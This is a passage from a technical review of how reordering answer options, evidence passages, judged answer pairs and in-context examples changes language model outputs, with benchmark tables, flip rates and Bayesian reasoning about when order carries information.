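$$\forall x\;\forall \pi\in G:\; f(\pi x)=f(x).$$

In the bridge example from the work on verifying small networks, partners may swap hands but opponents may not, so $G$ contains 4 of the 24 permutations: no swap, a swap within either team, or a swap within both. If the two teams trade all their cards, the prediction should switch to the other team, which is a form of equivariance.

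A medical record might list three test results from Monday followed by two from Tuesday, without a date on each result. Reordering results within a day doesn't change the task, but moving a result to another day might. Of the 120 permutations, the $3!\cdot2!=12$ that keep every result within its original day are allowed. The argument from adjacent swaps still applies within each day, so a proof has to cover three swaps, two for Monday and one for Tuesday.

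Benchmark builders have to make similar distinctions among answer options. The researchers behind *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a benchmark of questions on Portuguese law, shuffled the options, but 18 questions had options such as "both options a) and b)" or "none of the above". If an option referred to a letter, they kept all the options in their original order. If the last option referred to everything above it, they shuffled only the others, which for four options allows 6 of the 24 orders.

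Keeping the options in their original order is safe when one refers to others, but it is stricter than necessary. If the fourth option is "both A and B", the contents of A and B can trade places, and so can the third and fourth options, so four orders preserve the meaning. A tester can also allow every order by updating the reference. For example, if the content of B moves to C, "both A and B" becomes "both A and C". Replacing "none of the above" with "none of the other options" also lets that option move.

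Removing an option can change the meaning of another, even when the order stays fixed. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) uses questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, reduced to four options each. Three of its 400 items still have an "all of the above" or "none of the above" option, which now refers only to the options that remain.

Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *RoToR*, try to handle such mixed benchmarks automatically. For each question, they run both the original model and an order-invariant version of it, then take the more confident answer after adding 0.2 to the original's confidence. On MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B, the original averaged 65.5 percent accuracy over the reordered versions, the invariant version 62.8 percent and the combination 65.7 percent. These scores are weak evidence of whether the method can identify questions whose order matters, since it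 compares only confidence and doesn't check whether options refer to each other. The combination is also no longer guaranteed to be order-invariant, because the original model's confidence can change with the order.

Retrieved documents can have a partial symmetry too. When Chlon and colleagues tested questions with 3 to 60 passages of evidence, they divided the ranked passages into six consecutive bands to roughly preserve the retrieval order. If twelve passages form six bands of two and move only within their band, there are 64 possible orders instead of 479,001,600. Choosing six bands involves judging how much a small difference in rank matters.

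In *A tale of two test setups* (2019), shuffling the questions on an electricity and magnetism test affected students' scores only when the questions depended on one another. Software that randomizes an exam therefore needs a record of which questions belong together.

### Order as evidence of the writer's intent

The hardest cases are lists that look like sets but may have a meaningful order. Suppose someone asks for a laptop with "long battery life and low weight", and no affordable laptop has both. People often put important things first, so a salesperson might favor battery life slightly. A language model that must give the same answer to "low weight and long battery life" cannot use this clue.

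Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. Let $E$ be the set of requirements, $\pi$ their order and $z$ the user's real priority. Then

$$P(z\mid E,\pi)\;\propto\;P(\pi\mid E,z)\,P(z\mid E).$$

Order is evidence of intent if and only if the process that produced it depended on intent. Suppose both priorities are equally likely and writers put the more important requirement first 70 percent of the time. Seeing battery life first then raises the probability that it matters more from 0.5 to 0.7. If a website instead sorts the requirements alphabetically, $P(\pi\mid E,z)$ is the same for both priorities, so the probability stays at 0.5. If half of requests come from writers and half from the website, and the model can't distinguish them, the correct probability is 0.6.

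The best argument for letting order influence an answer is that ignoring order discards evidence. Search results are a stronger case than the laptop example because a search engine deliberately sorts them by estimated relevance. Yoon and colleagues also note that human language conveys part of its meaning through position, so models that learn from it become sensitive to order.

The argument against letting order change the answer is that models often receive lists whose order nobody chose for the reader. According to Huang and colleagues, the order of the options an AI agent considers usually comes from a list of software tools or the layout of a page. An update to either can change the agent's decision, and whoever controls the order can steer it. Liu and colleagues add that the order may vary from call to call, and that other software acts on the decision without human review.

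The order of the options can help predict the correct answer even when it is irrelevant to what a benchmark is meant to test. GPT-4o, which generated the questions for *LegalBench.PT*, tended to make the second option correct. Before the researchers shuffled the options, a model could have raised its score by favoring the second one, without knowing any more about Portuguese law.

Weak evidence should change a model's answer only when the model is otherwise unsure. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B only partly follows this pattern with order. In classification tasks with 20 options, shuffling the options changed more than a third of the answers on which the model was least certain, but also 7 percent of those on which it was nearly certain when it scored each option alone. The order of the categories in these tasks didn't reflect anyone's intent, so it gave the model no evidence to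 use.

When order carries information, the best solution is often to put that information into the segments themselves. A form can ask users to mark their priorities, and a search system can attach a rank or relevance score to each document. Even a fully invariant model can then use the information.

### Deciding which orders are equivalent

When prompt writers know that the order is arbitrary, a sentence such as "the options are in random order" makes their intent clear, but the order may still affect the model's answer. When Paruchuri and colleagues added a disclaimer about order to the prompts of five models, the average flip rate rose by 2 percentage points. Such a statement is more useful for telling testers that order shouldn't change the answer than for making the model less sensitive to order.

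For existing data, annotators can read an item in two orders and judge whether the correct answer changes. This judgment needs a control for ordinary disagreement, much as a flip rate needs one for decoder noise. *LegalBench.PT* discussed 13 missed questions with two lawyers and concluded that six were ambiguous and that the lawyers' answers were also valid. Two annotators could easily disagree about such a question without any reordering, so it is better to show both orders to the same person.

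If a program computes the reference answer, a tester can run it again on the reordered input to see whether the answer changes. This works for the coin, the arithmetic steps and many logic puzzles. For ordinary text, a search for words such as "above", "second" or "previous" finds the explicit references to order, and people have to check for the rest. An unchanged reference answer is enough to justify requiring the same final choice, but not the same probabilities. In the laptop example, battery life may remain the best guess while the correct confidence in it changes.

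A lower loss after averaging over orders does not show that the orders were equivalent either. Chlon and colleagues tested this averaging on tasks that they class as having meaningful order, including one that asks whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point. On that task, averaging over 16 orders reduced the loss from 1.862 to 1.468, while accuracy went from 65.0 to 64.4 percent. Averaging probabilities lowers the loss by making overconfident errors less confident, whether or not the order matters.

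## How much do answers change when the options are reordered?

When reordering the options doesn't change the task, the size of the effect depends on the model and the test method. A tester can search for the worst option order for each question, move every correct answer to the same position, or count how many answers change, and the results of these methods are not interchangeable.

### The first measurements

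Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on commonsense questions, logic puzzles and three subjects from MMLU. They used the correct answers to find, for each question, an order of the options that made the model succeed and another that made it fail, where such orders existed.

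| Task (number of options) | GPT-4: worst / original / best | InstructGPT: worst / original / best |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (5) | 71.7 / 84.3 / 94.6 | 48.3 / 72.3 / 91.4 |
| Logical deduction (3) | 84.2 / 92.3 / 97.3 | 24.6 / 64.0 / 98.7 |
| Abstract algebra (4) | 27.0 / 57.0 / 80.0 | 2.0 / 33.0 / 72.0 |
| High school chemistry (4) | 48.3 / 71.9 / 90.1 | 16.3 / 44.8 / 82.8 |
| Professional law (4) | 53.4 / 66.1 / 78.2 | 23.7 / 48.6 / 74.3 |

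The difference between the best-case and worst-case scores is the share of questions that the model gets right in one order and wrong in another. It ranges from 13 percentage points for GPT-4 to 74 for InstructGPT, both on logical deduction. This is closer to a flip rate than to a position spread, since the best order can differ from question to question. The best-case scores are little evidence of knowledge, because a program that guessed at random in each of the 24 orders of a four-option question would be right at least once 99.9 percent of the time.

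Adding worked examples to the prompt still left a large gap in accuracy between orderings. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspect that order matters mainly when a model is uncertain between two or three options, and a bias toward certain positions then determines its answer. Consistent with this, the gap grew with the error rate, and InstructGPT was also order-sensitive on more than 60 percent of the questions where GPT-4 was. Order had the most influence when the two most plausible options were first and last, and the least when they were adjacent.

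### Does the bias follow the label or the position?

A model may favor the first option because of its position in the list or because it is labeled A. Ordinary prompts can't distinguish the two, because A always comes first. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) first showed how strong the combined effect was by testing 20 models with the correct answer to every MMLU question moved to the same position.

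| Model | Original | Correct answer at A | B | C | D | Position spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 | 27.0 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 | 30.8 |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 7.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 | 13.3 |

The preferred option position differs between models, even between models of different sizes trained on the same data. Within one model, it varied less across subjects.

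Two further experiments separated label from position. In one, the researchers shuffled the letters themselves, so that the rows might read B, D, A, C from top to bottom. A model with a pure label bias toward A would now favor the third row, while a model with a pure position bias toward the first row would now favor B. In the other experiment, they removed the letters and had the model select the text of an option. They measured bias by computing, for each letter, the accuracy on questions whose correct answer has that letter, and taking the standard deviation of these accuracies. Without letters, the same calculation uses the places in the list. These are the results for gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions:

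| Prompt | MMLU: deviation | MMLU: accuracy | ARC: deviation | ARC: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in normal order | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |

The bias remained when the option letters no longer matched their usual positions, but it nearly disappeared when the letters were removed. Most of this model's bias was therefore label bias, which Zheng and colleagues call token bias. Using numbers, lowercase letters or letters in parentheses gave deviations between 3.8 and 8.1 on MMLU, so the bias isn't specific to capital letters.

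Results for other models were less clear-cut. Without the letters, llama-30B and falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias, and llama-2-70B became slightly more biased on both benchmarks, perhaps because its label bias and position bias had partly offset each other. Removing the letters also changed how the researchers determined the open models' answers. Instead of having the model predict a letter, they compared the probability it assigned to each option's text, adjusted for length. Some of the difference could come from this change in scoring.

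The open models in these tests never wrote an answer, even when the options had letters. The researchers counted the letter most likely to be the first token as the model's answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that a bias in these probabilities may not carry over to written answers, and that models trained to follow instructions choose more robustly than first-token tests suggest.

### Newer models on the same test

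In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the answer-moving test on eight newer models, from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion). They asked each model every MMLU question four times, with the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn, for 56,168 prompts per model, and graded the letter the model wrote. In the runs below, the models answered directly, with either zero or five examples in the prompt.

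| Model | Position spread, no examples | Position spread, five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

When models answer directly, position bias doesn't decline steadily with size, although Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less of it. The smallest model has the largest spread, but Qwen3-235B has almost twice the spread of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has five times the spread of its predecessor. The spreads shrink more consistently with size when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning.

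Worked examples can make the bias much worse. With five examples, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most stable model without examples but one of the less stable models with them. The examples may favor certain letters, for instance if their correct answers are unevenly distributed.

The researchers then tested 1,425 translated questions in each language. These runs used a step-by-step prompt, so the results aren't comparable with those for direct answers.

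| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
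| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

A model with a small spread in English can have a large one in another language. GPT-5.2's spread is 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's is below 4 points in every language except Arabic, where it reaches 29.5. Only DeepSeek-V4 has a small spread in all five languages. With samples of this size, differences of a point or two may be due to chance, but the outliers are far too large to be.

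The letters stayed in alphabetical order in all these runs, so the results don't separate label bias from position bias. They also give only a lower limit on how many answers change.

### An audit of 18 models

Paruchuri and colleagues counted the changed answers directly in an audit of 18 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Six are closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 12 are open-weight. The audit used 12 datasets and more than 400,000 runs, all from May 2026. The researchers fixed six orders of each item in advance and used the same orders for every model.

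The reordered segments were answer options (4 to 10 per question), short passages of evidence, ranked documents, images, and mixtures of text and images. The table gives the flip rates in percent.

| Model | Options | Passages | Ranked documents | Images | Mixed text and images | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 26 | 17 |
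| Gemini-Flash 3 | 17 | 20 | 13 | 14 | 26 | 18 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9 | 23 | 26 | 15 | 24 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 28 | 33 | 21 | 30 | 26 |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 23 | 40 | 27 | 31 | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27 | 34 | 29 | 26 | 38 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 9B | 40 | 41 | 28 | 20 | 52 | 36 |
| MedGemma 27B | 43 | 46 | 25 | 19 | 51 | 37 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 40 | 42 | 19 | 26 | 61 | 38 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 29 | 42 | 37 | 25 | 60 | 39 |
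| Kimi-VL-A3B | 45 | 46 | 28 | 18 | 59 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 4B | 46 | 47 | 23 | 33 | 53 | 40 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 44 | 46 | 19 | 33 | 57 | 40 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 45 | 50 | 28 | 23 | 65 | 42 |
| MedGemma 4B | 57 | 58 | 34 | 19 | 77 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 2B | 67 | 57 | 41 | 58 | 71 | 59 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79 | 72 | 41 | 35 | 84 | 62 |
| Average of all 18 | 36 | 41 | 26 | 24 | 50 | 35 |

No model was order-invariant. Gemini-Pro 3.1 came closest, with a mean flip rate of 13.4 percent, and ChatGPT 5.5 had the lowest flip rate on answer options, at 9 percent. Comparisons between columns are less reliable than comparisons between models. Some items have only two documents and therefore only two orders, which gives the answer fewer chances to flip. Grading by a language model also adds errors in the mixed column.

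More capable models flipped less. The rank correlation between the audit's estimate of capability and the mean flip rate was −0.95, where −1 means the two rankings are exact opposites. This link is partly arithmetic, because a model that answers an item correctly in all six orders can't flip on it, so high accuracy limits the flip rate. Paruchuri and colleagues also estimate both numbers from the same runs, and models from one company are not independent cases. In the Qwen3.5-VL family, the mean flip rate fell from 62 percent for the smallest model to 31 percent for the largest, but InternVL3.5 barely improved from 4 to 38 billion parameters.

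For the two Gemini models, the same-order control at temperature 0 shows how much of this is decoder noise.

| Test | Gemini-Pro 3.1: same order / six orders | Gemini-Flash 3: same order / six orders |
|---|---|---|
| Medical images (MedFrameQA) | 3% / 10% | 10% / 14% |
| Medical evidence passages (MedXpertQA) | 11% / 20% | 15% / 21% |

When MMLU-Pro's answer options were reordered, about 51 to 75 percent of the flip rate remained after subtracting the noise. The best model's flip rate of 13.4 percent therefore overstates the effect of order alone, perhaps by a third to a half if the other tests resemble these. At temperatures of 0.7 and above, the instability that reordering the options added beyond noise fell from about 5 points to about 2, because noise alone changed many answers. The other 16 models have no matching control at temperature 0, so it's unclear how much of their higher flip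 rates comes from order.

Reordering also changes more answers when the choice is harder. When the two Gemini models chose a software tool from a list and the request clearly matched one tool, reordering the tool descriptions changed none of 200 choices. On a harder set of requests, it changed 52 percent of the choices for Gemini-Pro and 55 percent for Gemini-Flash. This fits the suspicion from 2023 that order affects answers mostly when a model is uncertain.

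Paruchuri and colleagues asked seven models to state their confidence on medical questions and compared the doubt each model expressed with its flip rate. Every model's flip rate was higher than its expressed doubt, by 9 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 62 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini, so stated confidence may not adequately warn users that an answer could flip.

### Order effects in model judges

Developers often have a language model judge which of two answers is better, since human judges are slow and expensive. The prompt lists the two answers as options, and swapping their order should not change which one wins.

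In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare pairs of answers to 80 questions, showing each pair in both orders. The models' verdicts often changed with the order, even though the prompt told them not to let it affect their judgment.

| Judge | Comparison | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Verdicts that changed |
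|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

When judging pairs of answers, GPT-4 favored the first and ChatGPT the second. Order mattered most for close pairs. GPT-4's verdicts were unstable when its scores for the two answers, on a scale of 1 to 10, differed by at most one point, and fairly stable when they differed by three or more. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested close pairs by using two answers from the same model to each question, and found that most judges favored the first. One judge, Claude-v1, also showed label bias, favoring whichever answer was named "Assistant A".

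Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report more recent measurements, from March and April 2026, in *Reliability without Validity*. They swapped the order of the answers in MT-Bench, whose reference verdicts are human preferences, and in JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively better. The table shows eight of their 17 judges. Its last column gives the average share of repeated runs that agreed with the judge's majority verdict, a measure of decoder noise.

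| Judge | Reversed on MT-Bench | Reversed on JudgeBench | Agreement of repeated runs, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 96.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 9.5% | 12.1% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 93.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 93.9% |
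| Average of all 17 | 9.9% | 17.3% | 95.0% |

When the order of the options is swapped, the best judge models now reverse only 2 to 4 percent of their verdicts, even though the researchers turned off or limited built-in reasoning where they could. Thirteen of the 17 judges did worse on JudgeBench, which has harder comparisons. Repeating a test in the same order can miss this sensitivity. Qwen3 8B's verdicts agreed almost perfectly across repeated runs, but swapping the order reversed more than a third of them.

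A high reversal rate need not come from a preference for one place. Suppose a judge never declares a tie. A pair with a stable verdict contributes one win for the first place and one for the second, and only reversed pairs can upset the balance. If $F_1$ is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first answer both times and $F_2$ the share in which it picks the second both times, then

$$P(\text{first wins})-\tfrac12=\frac{F_1-F_2}{2}.$$

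A judge with many reversals in both directions would look unbiased by this measure. Norman and colleagues report its size for each judge, from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B on MT-Bench. The formula limits the bias to half the reversal rate, or about 0.095 for Qwen3 8B, so the reported 0.192 doesn't fit. Ties or differences between the two test procedures may explain the discrepancy, so the reversal rates are the safer evidence.

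Judges don't always favor the first answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that three judges tended to favor the second on SummEval, a collection of text summaries. When Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders, it chose the second answer 794 times and the first once. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A developer therefore can't correct for order by assuming a first-answer bias.

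Reversals also limit how accurate a judge can be. As *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out, a judge that reverses its verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other. If a share $F$ of the pairs reverses and the judge is right on a share $a$ of the rest, its average accuracy over both orders is

$$(1-F)\,a+\frac F2 .$$

GPT-4o mini changes its verdict on 38 percent of JudgeBench pairs when the two answers are swapped. Each changed verdict is correct in at most one of the two orders, so accuracy averaged over both orders can't exceed 81 percent, even if every stable verdict is correct. Swapping the answers doesn't lower accuracy by itself, so a judge's score in one fixed order may not reveal this inconsistency.

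### Scores and leaderboards

In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) shuffled the options of MMLU questions. GPT-4o scored 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 both before and after, while GPT-4o mini fell from 0.76 to 0.73. When the models had to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, shuffling lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.53 to 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.56 to 0.51. Shuffling tends to lower scores, possibly because the models saw some of these questions in their original order during training. If so, the original scores are too high.

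How far order can distort a score depends on how the test assigns it. Suppose the correctness of 30 percent of the questions depends on order, each of these is equally likely to come out right or wrong, and the tester shuffles every question independently. The standard deviation of the score due to order is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30\cdot0.25}{N}},$$

or 1.9 percentage points for $N=200$ questions and 0.2 points for the 14,042 questions of MMLU. On a large benchmark, independent shuffling makes the average score fairly reliable even if the individual answers are not. On a small one, it can reverse the ranking of two similar models.

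The effect of answer position doesn't average out in this way when the correct answers are placed systematically. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, gpt-3.5-turbo led llama-30B by 14 points with the original answer key and trailed it by 3 when every correct answer was at A. RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, has a similar problem. According to Norman and colleagues, a standard program for loading it puts the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always chose the first answer would get a perfect score. They randomized the order to avoid this.

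Leaderboards based on model judges are more sensitive to answer order, because a new model is often compared with a fixed opponent. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B would have ranked far below or far above its opponent depending on which answer came first. Presenting every pair in both orders removes the advantage of position but doubles the number of judgments.

Order sensitivity doesn't always change how models rank. Paruchuri and colleagues ranked their six closed models on all items and again on only the items whose answers agreed in all six orders, and the two rankings were identical. Six models are too few to generalize from, and their scores may have been further apart than those of adjacent models on a crowded leaderboard.

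Stricter scoring reveals sensitivity to option order. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a four-option question as solved only if the model answers correctly in all 24 orders. The 2023 experiments used the same worst-case score, under which GPT-4 solved 27 percent of the abstract algebra questions instead of 57. As a less demanding alternative, Paruchuri and colleagues propose publishing a flip rate alongside accuracy. None of the model cards they checked (documents in which developers describe their models) included one.

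## How much does the order of worked examples in a prompt matter?

A prompt can also contain a list of worked examples, and their order is often as arbitrary as the order of answer options. A prompt with three examples might look like this:

```
Review: The acting is superb. Sentiment: positive
Review: Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: negative
Review: I laughed from start to finish. Sentiment: positive
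Review: The plot makes no sense. Sentiment:
```

The model should continue with "negative". In-context learning means learning a task from such examples without changing the model's weights. The three examples can be ordered in six ways, and the last review should get the same label in all of them.

### From near chance to near the best

Zhao and colleagues showed in 2021 that changing only the order of the examples could shift GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, according to *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four movie-review examples on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave an accuracy above 85 percent, close to that of models trained on the full dataset, while others gave about 50 percent, which is chance for two labels.

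A good order for one model could be a bad one for another. One order scored 88.7 percent with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6 percent with the next largest. Between two sizes of GPT-3, the rank correlation of the 24 orders' scores was only 0.05. No pattern of labels, such as alternating positive and negative, worked well across models. Adding more examples raised accuracy but didn't reliably reduce the variation between orders.

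With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every review the same label. Lu and colleagues used this symptom to choose an order without labeled test data. Their method has the model continue each of the 24 prompts, which produces new reviews in the style of the examples. It pools these reviews, discards the labels the model wrote for them, and has the model classify the whole pool under each order. If $p_v$ is the share of the pool that receives label $v$, the order's score is the entropy

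$$-\sum_v p_v\log p_v .$$

Entropy is highest when all labels are equally common. With logarithms to base 2, an order that makes the model label 95 percent of the pool positive scores 0.29, and one that makes it label 55 percent positive scores 0.99. The method keeps the four orders with the highest scores. For a GPT-2 model with 0.8 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on movie reviews from 74.5 to 84.8 percent, compared with 88.9 percent for the four best orders. Across eleven tasks and all model sizes, the average relative improvement was 13 percent. However, the score can only detect lopsided predictions, so a model that assigned labels at random would get nearly the highest score.

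The largest GPT-3 was much less sensitive to example order on movie reviews, where its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The standard deviation was still 7.3 points on Subj, a task that involves classifying sentences as subjective or objective.

### Order compared with the choice of examples

Most research on in-context learning has concentrated on which examples to include. Li and colleagues measured whether that choice really matters more than order. For each task, they built 10 sets of examples, put each set in 10 orders, and computed the accuracy $a_{ij}$ of set $i$ in order $j$ on 500 test questions. To apply the same order to different sets, they first sorted every set in a standard way, by label and then alphabetically, and then applied the same permutation. The two measures are

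$$\text{order}=\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\operatorname{std}_j(a_{ij}),\qquad \text{selection}=\frac1{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\operatorname{std}_i(a_{ij}).$$

The average deviation in accuracy was 1.97 percentage points for order and 2.25 for selection. The table shows the smallest and largest model of each family, also in percentage points.

| Model | Order | Selection | Selection ÷ order |
|---|---|---|---|
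| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Gemma 2B | 2.17 | 2.79 | 1.29 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.61 | 1.70 | 1.06 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2.04 | 2.09 | 1.02 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 1.15 | 1.45 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3 1B | 1.84 | 2.00 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek distill 1.5B | 3.62 | 3.64 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek distill 7B | 2.87 | 2.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
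| GPT-5 nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

GPT-5 nano has the lowest ratio, so order mattered more for it, relative to selection, than for any other model. Li and colleagues call it the most order-sensitive model, but three others have larger order deviations. Larger models were usually less sensitive to order. Llama 3 was the main exception, largely because the 8B model had an order deviation of 8.8 points on DBpedia, a task of sorting descriptions into 14 categories. In a later experiment on the same task, a Llama model of this size averaged 33 percent accuracy over many orders and reached 64 percent with a well-chosen one.

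In classification, the choice of examples had only 9 percent more influence than their order, but in math problems, where the model writes out a solution, it had 46 percent more.

Two features of the study design may make order and selection look more alike than they are. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs on identical prompts, so decoder noise adds an unknown amount to both numbers. The selection measure can also include some of the effect of order. If each order helps some sets and hurts others, with no order better overall, changing the set also changes how well the order suits it. Since independent variances add, the effect of the set itself would then be about $\sqrt{2.25^2-1.97^2}\approx1.1$ points, roughly half the effect of order. However, the study used each set for all 500 questions, and selection could matter much more with methods that pick the most relevant examples for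 each question.

Good orders didn't transfer between the two math datasets in the study, GSM8K and MATH. The table gives the average accuracy of nine models with eight examples.

| Order used | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Average of random orders | 40.0% | 14.8% |
| Best order for the same dataset | 43.9% | 18.8% |
| Best order for the other dataset | 40.0% | 14.5% |

An order that worked well on one dataset was no better than average on the other. This is expected because an order in this experiment is a rearrangement of an alphabetical list of examples, and the third example alphabetically in one dataset is unrelated to the third in another.

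### Tasks with small order effects

The order of the examples often makes little difference on MMLU, though this varies by model. Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 MMLU questions, with eight worked examples in 16 random orders. The probability of the correct answer had an average standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points across orders, and the top answer usually stayed the same. When they averaged the probabilities over all 16 orders, the model got 359 questions wrong, and 319 of these were wrong in every order. Li and colleagues found a deviation of only 0.7 points in this model's MMLU accuracy, but 5.3 points for Gemma-3 27B.

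Lee, Lin and Diao (2026), in *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations*, tested whether the order of example images matters. They trained a program to pick eight examples for each question, then shuffled the eight and compared the errors of Gemma 3 4B, a small multimodal model.

| Task | Average error, original order | Average error, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Age of a face, in years | 7.05 | 6.51 |
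| Aesthetic rating of a photo | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| Attractiveness of a face | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Image quality, natural photos | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Image quality, artificial distortions | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Lee and colleagues describe the results as nearly identical. That fits the last task, but shuffling reduced the error on attractiveness by 21 percent and increased the error on natural photos by 16 percent. In the table, the order in which the program had picked the images was not consistently better than a random one. In the age task, selection mattered far more than order. Eight random images gave an error of 14.86 years, about twice the error with the selected images in either order.

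Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) provide less direct evidence in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*. They tested DEmO, a method for overcoming order sensitivity, on tasks that models can solve only by learning a rule from the examples. On a text-format-checking task, DEmO raised Gemma 2-2B's accuracy from 7 to 85 percent but left Qwen3-4B's at 17 percent. They say DEmO processes each example separately, so the smaller model's gain may come from having less to process at once rather than from order.

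These results suggest that order matters less when the model can do the task without much help from the examples. A current model doesn't need examples to learn what a positive review is, but the line between "subjective" and "objective" in Subj depends more on the dataset's conventions. Order affected the largest GPT-3 on Subj, and it still affects newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters there, though it hardly affects them on movie reviews.

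### What a Bayesian learner would do

If someone draws worked examples at random from a large pool, the examples are exchangeable, like the ones and zeros from the coin-like source discussed earlier. In symbols, for observations $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and any permutation $\pi$,

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_n)=P(z_{\pi(1)},\dots,z_{\pi(n)}).$$

A Bayesian learner for such data assumes that an unknown quantity $\theta$, such as the bias of a coin, governs all observations, which are independent once $\theta$ is known. It starts with a prior $p(\theta)$ and assigns the data the probability

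$$P(z_1,\dots,z_n)=\int \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(z_i\mid\theta)\Big)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

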